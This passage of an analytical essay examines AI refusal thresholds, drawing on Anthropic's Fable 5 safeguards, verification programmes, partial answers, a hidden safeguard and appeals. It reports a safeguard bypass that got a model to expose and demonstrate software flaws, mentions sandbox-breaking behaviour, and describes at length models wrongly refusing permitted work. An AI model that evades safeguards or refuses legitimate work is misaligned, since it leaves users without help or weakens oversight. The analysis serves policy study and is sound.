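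The published average did not show this difference. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but suppose 2% of all sessions were about biology and the classifier interrupted every one. Biology would add only two percentage points to the average, while a biologist would never get an answer from Fable 5 about her own subject. The French site Developpez.com reported, in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, that security researchers also set off the filters with simple tasks such as analysing code.

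### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

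The order required a distinction that Anthropic's systems couldn't make, so American customers lost access along with everyone else. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so the loss was milder than a complete refusal. A chatbot similarly can't tell a developer from an attacker when both send the same words. Any special rule for one kind of user or harm raises the same difficulty, because the system has to be able to recognise that kind.

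The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

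Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. Officials could also have reasoned that safeguards which failed on a minor task might fail on a serious one. Anthropic says the officials' letter gave no specific details of their concern, so it is hard to tell how much weight the officials gave to uplift.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers therefore faced more wrongful refusals because of a bypass that Anthropic itself considered minor. Critics of separate rules worry about cases like this, in which the cybersecurity rule became stricter after an alarming report even though no one had shown that the harm was greater than Anthropic had thought.

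### Four categories of security work

Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
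| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to attacks, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic sorted these tasks by comparing their value to attackers with their value to defenders, which amounts to comparing *H* with *C*. Some prohibited tasks have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but Anthropic blocks requests for help with this because evasion is so common in real attacks.

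For finding flaws, the line between high and low risk depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. The same task therefore moves into the more lenient category when other models learn to do it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it before anyone else could would have been a severe problem, but the same bypass today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

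Legal standards of proof don't loosen like this just because time passes, but it makes sense for refusal standards to, because withholding an answer that everyone else provides burdens legitimate users and protects hardly anyone. But if each company relaxes its rules whenever its competitors' models catch up, the whole industry could become steadily more permissive without anyone deciding that it should. The comparison also depends on how well the company knows what other models can do, and those models change every month.

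The categories describe what Anthropic intends, but practice can differ. Taking malware apart is on the benign list, yet in the study of student defenders, models from 2024 refused about a third of requests to analyse malware. A developer who reads the list can't be sure that her request will go through, especially if it is in the low-risk category, where Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests.

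These categories exclude fraud unless it involves malware or other hacking. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics but doesn't say which. Scams probably affect far more people than attacks on power stations do. But helping one scammer usually does much less harm, so a more lenient rule for fraud is consistent with the formula.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic relaxed its biology rules first. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic defended the remaining block by noting that American intelligence agencies think several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If the malicious users include government scientists, those scientists will be good at disguising a dangerous project as ordinary research.

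In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a drop in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to a working virologist, who may have seen no improvement.

Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity rules in Fable 5.1, released on September 1. It told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session because the classifiers had become more precise and the model could now look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model.

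A more precise classifier can spare legitimate users without helping more attackers. Permitting a whole task that used to be blocked also helps the attackers who ask for it, so a company that does this has to believe that defenders benefit more. That is probably true of finding vulnerabilities, since defenders can fix what they find. Anthropic didn't say how much of the 60% came from each change.

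The new permission also makes the July classifier look less useful. Anthropic had trained it to stop a technique that mostly revealed software flaws, and two months later it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for them openly. The company may have learned something in between that justified the change. If not, the extra refusals programmers got over the summer made hardly anyone safer.

Fable 5.1 also provided a rare measurement of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. The safeguards therefore prevented Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could do, though some of the gap may be chance.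 Flat refusals would probably have lowered the score further, because Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and may have completed some of them.

Joseph Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

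Together, the two cuts in cybersecurity would leave about 16% of the earlier blocks, and the two in biology would leave about 9% of those at launch. Both figures are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different ways. They also don't measure how much more help malicious users now get. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, for which it had found no evidence of a critical bypass. "Critical" is the top level of its severity scale, so less serious bypasses may exist.

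OpenAI takes a different approach to biology, focusing on prolonged patterns of misuse, according to NTI. The two companies may disagree about how much one answer helps an attacker, or about how much a refusal hinders a researcher.

### Five kinds of harm compared

One of the better measurements of uplift comes from biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2, some of them on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The corresponding estimate for the weaker Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

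But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved a lot of time on plans that graders thought unlikely to work. The 15 days were also an estimate, since no second group did the same work unaided. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement over earlier models is modest, but doubts that exercises like this one would give advance warning of a much more dangerous model.

The table compares biology with four other kinds of harm. Entries marked M rest on some measurement, and those marked J are judgements.

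| Kind of harm | Severity | Uplift | Base rate of malicious users | Cost of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Up to mass death (J) | About 15 working days saved in one exercise, with low feasibility (M) | Probably very low (J) | Minutes for a student, perhaps a delayed medicine for a researcher (J) |
| Cybersecurity | From a defaced website to a failed power grid (J) | Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, Opus 5.5 81.3% (M) | Probably higher than in biology, because attacks can pay (J) | About 5 points on a coding test (M), or a flaw left unfixed (J) |
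| Fraud | Mostly money, but often many victims (J) | Small for one message, larger for thousands (J) | About a quarter of scam-related use at OpenAI (M) | Usually minutes (J) |
| Self-harm information | Injury or death of the user (J) | Small for facts that are easy to find (J) | Close to zero, since few users mean to hurt anyone else (J) | Someone in danger may stop asking for help (J) |
| Harassment | Distress, sometimes violence (J) | Small for one message, larger for thousands (J) | Probably high for requests to abuse a named private person (J) | Small for most users, larger for moderators and victims (J) |

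Even the measured entries are only indirect evidence. The cybersecurity test, for example, shows how much better Mythos 5.2 is than Opus 5.5 at finding previously published flaws, but not how many more attacks would succeed. The severity entries are all judgements, and biology differs from the other kinds of harm mainly in severity.

The table still supports some differences in treatment. In biology, a company can reasonably refuse a very large number of legitimate users to stop one malicious one, as long as it limits the strict rule to questions where the model could plausibly help with a weapon. In cybersecurity, legitimate users have more to lose and the possible harms vary enormously, so dividing the subject by task, as Anthropic does, makes more sense than using one threshold for all of it, even if some tasks are in the wrong category.

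For fraud, a higher share of users are malicious, but the harm from each scammer is limited. A system should refuse when the request itself is suspicious, such as a request to invent a life story for a fake investment adviser, and otherwise it should usually help. A company may do better to look for accounts that send thousands of similar messages, since AI helps scammers largely by letting them operate at scale.

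Self-harm doesn't fit the ratio well. A person who asks about dangerous doses because she is thinking of suicide isn't a malicious user, since she doesn't mean to harm anyone else, but she could use the answer to kill herself. If the system refuses her, the person refused is also the person the refusal is meant to protect. A flat refusal may still harm her if it leaves her feeling judged, so how the system replies may matter more than where the company sets a threshold.

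For example, Anthropic found at Fable 5's launch that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app, and planned to address it when training later models. A classifier that blocked the subject, like the one for biology, would have cut off the people who most needed a good answer.

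Harassment usually has a particular victim, and the request often reveals who it is. Asking for a hundred insulting messages to a former girlfriend is strong evidence of malice, while asking why a message is insulting is not. The system can therefore be fairly strict about the first kind of request without refusing many legitimate users. But Khorramrouz and Levy's results suggest that a company could choose a sensible separate threshold for harassment and still protect some groups less than others.

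## Reducing wrongful refusals through verification, partial help and appeal

Changing a refusal threshold only changes which mistakes a system makes. If a company raises its refusal threshold for biology, its system will refuse fewer drug researchers and help more would-be poisoners. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the company has to get better at telling these two groups apart. It can also offer partial help and correct some mistakes afterwards.

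### Better judgement or a different threshold

Suppose two companies test their systems on the same harmless and harmful requests, each with a lenient threshold and then a strict one.

| System and setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 1% | 5% |
| A, strict | 5% | 1% |
| B, lenient | 10% | 40% |
| B, strict | 40% | 10% |

When either company moves its threshold, it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. But company A is better at recognising harmful requests, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than company B, whatever thresholds the two use. Company B would gain more from improving its system than from searching for the best threshold.

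Real models differ about as much. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, using four collections of prompts and more than seven million responses. Other AI models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. These are the results for five of the models on one collection, OR-Bench:

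| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen did far better on both.

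A correlation near zero between the two error rates doesn't rule out a trade-off. In the invented table, every change of threshold trades one error for the other, yet the correlation across the four rows is about 0.03, as close to zero as in the audit. B's poorer judgement raises both error rates, differences in threshold push them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel out. Al Hasan and Biswas tested each model only as its developer had released it, so their correlation compares different models and doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one of them stricter.

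The correlation is also imprecise: with only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The judges largely agreed about which responses were refusals, but their verdicts on harmful answers varied substantially.

The harmless and harmful prompts also had different wording, so a good enough model could in principle have handled them all correctly. Some of the mistakes were certainly avoidable. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Its developer could fix that without helping any malicious users. But when a programmer and an attacker both type "find vulnerabilities in my code", no model can tell them apart without information from outside the text.

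### Who can get verified

Providers can learn more by checking who the user is. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give vetted professionals a less restricted service. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", although users can still review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for if they need more.

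| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

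An individual has to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number and describes its security work. The evidence gets harder to produce in the higher tiers. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

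Approval doesn't remove all safeguards. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some of the work their tier allows.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. The public version sends such requests to a weaker model. By September 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released a newer model, which is available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

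OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber places fewer restrictions on defensive work by security professionals who verify their identity. In a post on bubbles.town, a blogger who had enrolled and then applied to Anthropic's programme described the two as similar. OpenAI is stricter about biology. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits that organisation's mission.

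Anthropic's description of its cyber programme doesn't give the number of applicants or rejections. The only hint about uptake is that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Without a rejection rate, outsiders can't tell how many legitimate professionals the programme leaves out.

### Two groups instead of one

Verification splits users into groups with different proportions of malicious users. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to write an exploit, and 100 of them are malicious. The company considers helping one malicious user as bad as refusing 1,000 legitimate ones, so it refuses any group in which more than about 0.1% of users are malicious. Here the rate is 1%, so it refuses everyone. It then offers verification, and 6,000 legitimate users and two malicious ones pass.

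| | Legitimate users | Malicious users | Share malicious | Decision | Harm, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | Refuse | 9,900 |
| Verified users | 6,000 | 2 | 0.03% | Answer | 2,000 |
| Unverified users | 3,900 | 98 | 2.5% | Refuse | 3,900 |

Total harm falls from 9,900 to 5,900, although the threshold hasn't moved. The company now helps 6,000 legitimate users it used to refuse, but also two malicious ones.

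The unverified users now look more suspicious because so many legitimate users have left their group, so they can lose answers they used to get. If one wrongful compliance were only 60 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would be about 1.6%. The company would have answered all 10,000 people before it introduced verification, but afterwards it should refuse the unverified group. Total harm would still fall from 6,000 to about 4,000, and the company would help two malicious users instead of 100. However, 3,900 legitimate users would lose answers they would have received without verification.

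A company could therefore use a verification programme to justify stricter rules for everyone else, arguing that honest professionals can apply. That argument holds only if most of them can and do. In the example, almost 98% of the unverified users are still legitimate.

### Privacy, exclusion and misuse

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for Claude without its filters, although some filters remain. Anthropic retains participants' data by default to look for misuse. A security team's data may include unfixed flaws in its own systems, which anyone who stole the data could exploit. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud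 systems they control. Independent bug hunters probably have no such exemption and have less bargaining power, so they may have to give up the most privacy.

Verification also favours people who belong to institutions. A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access but can't apply as an individual for the tier that covers penetration testing. Users of the free version can't join at all. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A retired virologist or a member of a community laboratory may be just as harmless as a university employee, but has no employer to vouch for them.

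Some organisations can't get access either. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons the company might reject an organisation, including the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access, the legal environment it works in, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries, but a hospital's security team could be refused because of the country it is in, much like the residents of the first country in the toxin example.

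Belonging to an institution is also weak evidence of good intentions when the malicious user may be a government. A scientist in a state weapons programme can have a real name and employer, and a research purpose that fits the employer's mission. A company that checks only these things will approve her, so it also has to judge the institution.

In the example with 10,000 users, the company would do better to refuse the whole verified group only if it mistakenly verified more than six malicious users. But malicious users who can pass the checks are probably more capable than the rest. If each of them would do five times as much harm, the two in the example would together do as much harm as 10,000 wrongful refusals, while verification prevents only 6,000. The company would then do better to refuse the whole group.

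A criminal can also steal a verified account instead of applying for one. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in the higher tiers to use phishing-resistant logins and devices they control, and to run background checks on staff. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins too. The company can also withdraw access. This deters misuse better than a refusal does, because a security firm that loses its access for misuse may also lose its customers, while an anonymous scammer can open another account.

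Despite these drawbacks, verification seems well worthwhile for penetration testing and drug research, where a wrongful refusal is expensive and professionals can usually show what they do. It makes less sense for questions that many ordinary people ask, since few would hand over a passport to save ten minutes. Professionals also need to apply early. A two-day review is quicker than the several working days that techtipsy's engineer complained about, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face's staff, who discovered the block while investigating a break-in.

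### Answers between yes and no

A system that can't tell a legitimate user from a malicious one can still give an answer that is more useful to the legitimate user. If a student and a poisoner both ask how a toxin damages nerves, a general explanation may be all the student needs, while the poisoner also needs quantities and a method. The system can give both of them the explanation and leave out the quantities and method.

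OpenAI calls this approach safe completions and used it to train GPT-5, which it released in 2025. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. OpenAI reported that this made models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

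The threshold formula can show when a partial answer is worth giving. Let *a* be the share of the full answer's value that a legitimate user still gets, and *b* the share of the uplift that a malicious user still gets. As before, *p* is the probability of malice, *H* the harm of helping a malicious user and *C* the harm of refusing a legitimate one. The expected costs are:

- Full answer: *pH*
- Partial answer: *pbH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*C*
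- Refusal: (1 − *p*)*C*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the cost of the partial answer is a weighted average of the other two costs, so it can never be lower than both. Giving everyone half an answer would therefore gain nothing. A partial answer can be the best choice only if *a* is larger than *b*, that is, if it keeps a larger share of the value for legitimate users than of the uplift for malicious ones.

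Suppose partial help keeps 80% of the value and 10% of the uplift, and that *H* is 1,000 times *C*. The table gives the expected harm for four groups, measured in wrongful refusals, with the lowest figure in bold.

| Group | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 legitimate users, 1 malicious | **1,000** | 2,100 | 9,999 |
| 1,999 legitimate users, 1 malicious | 1,000 | **500** | 1,999 |
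| 499 legitimate users, 1 malicious | 1,000 | **200** | 499 |
| 49 legitimate users, 1 malicious | 1,000 | 110 | **49** |

Partial answers reduce the total harm in the second and third groups, but they benefit legitimate users only in the third, where 499 of them get some help instead of none. In the second group, the 1,999 legitimate users would otherwise have got a full answer, and each loses a fifth of its value to make one malicious user less dangerous.

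The value of *a* also varies between people. A general explanation of a toxin may satisfy a student but be useless to a toxicologist, who needs the same details as the poisoner. Partial answers therefore do little for the professionals whom refusals hurt most, and verification suits them better. Attackers can also combine partial answers, as with Wybitul's mundane questions, so a system that judges each answer separately may reveal more than its designers intended.

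Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model for virology questions is another kind of partial help. It works well if the weaker model is nearly as good for ordinary purposes and much less useful for making weapons, but that isn't guaranteed. In the bacteriophage exercise that Mowshowitz cites, Opus 5.5 saved an estimated 56% as much time as Mythos 5.2. If that were a fair measure of uplift, falling back from Mythos to Opus would make sense only if legitimate users kept more than 56% of the value.

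### Lesser penalties for less certain guilt

Teichman (2017), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, argues that criminal law has something like a partial answer, even though a defendant is found either guilty or not guilty. Lawmakers create lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences, so in practice the penalty rises with the strength of the evidence. If the police find a man outside a jeweller's shop at night with a crowbar, a prosecutor who can't prove that he tried to break in may still be able to prove that he was preparing to. With more evidence she could charge him with attempted burglary, and with more still, with the completed burglary.

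On this account, courts already punish some people whose guilt of the more serious crime is in doubt, even though each conviction formally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Teichman defends this practice on psychological, economic and expressive grounds, including that a conviction keeps its social meaning if courts never openly admit to convicting people on weaker evidence.

A chatbot has less need for this indirect method, because giving a partial answer doesn't condemn anyone and the company can openly say that it is responding to uncertainty. Halving a prison sentence halves the harm to an innocent person, but it also gives up much of the protection from a guilty one. A chatbot, by contrast, can choose which parts of an answer to leave out, so it may be able to remove most of the danger while keeping most of the value.

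Graded penalties and partial answers give judges and companies a milder option, which they may use on people they would previously have left alone, as happened to the second group in the table. A company that reports fewer refusals should therefore also report how many full answers it has replaced with partial ones.

### When users can't see the safeguard

A partial answer is fairer if the user knows that it is partial. Anthropic ignored this when it originally gave Fable 5 a hidden safeguard against requests about advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company described the safeguard in a 319-page document about the model. The public could therefore find out that the safeguard existed, but not when the system had applied it.

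Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, mocked the idea of a model that would help with Alzheimer's research but become "a bit dumb" about the AI part. Anthropic apologised when it made the safeguard visible.

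Anthropic had a real reason for hiding the safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target fewer requests and produce very few false positives. In effect, Anthropic chose to make fewer wrongful refusals rather than be more honest about them.

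But a hidden error can do much more damage than a visible one. Suppose the hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 300 answers in a million, and each user loses $500 by spending a day building on bad advice, for a total of $150,000. A visible safeguard might wrongly catch 3,000 requests in a million, but if each user sees the notice and loses only $5 finding help elsewhere, the total is $15,000. Secrecy also affects people whose answers the safeguard never changed. When an AI researcher gets a poor answer, she can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard weakened the answer, so she has to check the good answers too.

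Hiding a safeguard from the most dangerous users can still be argued for. An attacker who is notified knows to rephrase the request or try another model, while one who unknowingly receives a useless answer could waste weeks on it. This might justify secrecy if nearly everyone affected were malicious, but not if most were legitimate users, as they are when the refusal threshold is low.

A company can tell users which subject triggered a safeguard, but not which words, to limit what attackers learn. Anthropic now does roughly this for AI development. Users see each time the system falls back to another model, and developers who use the API get a reason for each refusal. Willison was glad that the safeguard would be visible, since he could at least argue with it, but he would rather the company dropped it altogether.

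### Appeals

Appealing a single refusal usually isn't worth anyone's time. A user who has lost ten minutes won't spend another ten filling out a form and then wait for an answer when she could rephrase the question or ask another chatbot. Appeals make more sense for bans, and for professionals whose work the system blocks repeatedly.

In an email to a customer of its cyber programme, Anthropic (2026) says that approved users who think a classifier has blocked permitted work can send in the details. Staff then review the block and use the report to improve the safeguards. Requests to develop ransomware stay blocked for all users. Rejected applicants have a weaker remedy. Anthropic says they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but it also decides the new application.

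A person who reviews an appeal by rereading the same conversation can catch obvious mistakes, such as the refusal of the proud Jewish user, but can't tell a developer from an attacker any better than a classifier can. Appeals are much more useful when they give the reviewer new information, such as evidence that the developer owns the program she was testing.

Suppose a company has banned 1,000 legitimate users and 1,000 malicious ones. Of the legitimate users, 600 appeal and 480 succeed. Of the malicious users, 300 appeal with invented stories and 30 succeed. About 6% of the reinstated users are therefore malicious. That is below the 9% threshold for a ban in the earlier example of the freelance programmer, so the company was right to reinstate them. If malicious users then learn which stories work and 150 succeed instead of 30, the share rises to 24%, and the reviewers should ask for better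 evidence.

The 400 legitimate users who never appealed would remain banned in either case. Some may not know that they can appeal, and others may assume that nobody will read their appeal. Anthropic's figures suggest that this group could be large, since very few people appeal its bans. A company could help them by reviewing a random sample of uncontested bans. If it found many mistakes of one kind, it could reverse all the similar bans without waiting for appeals.
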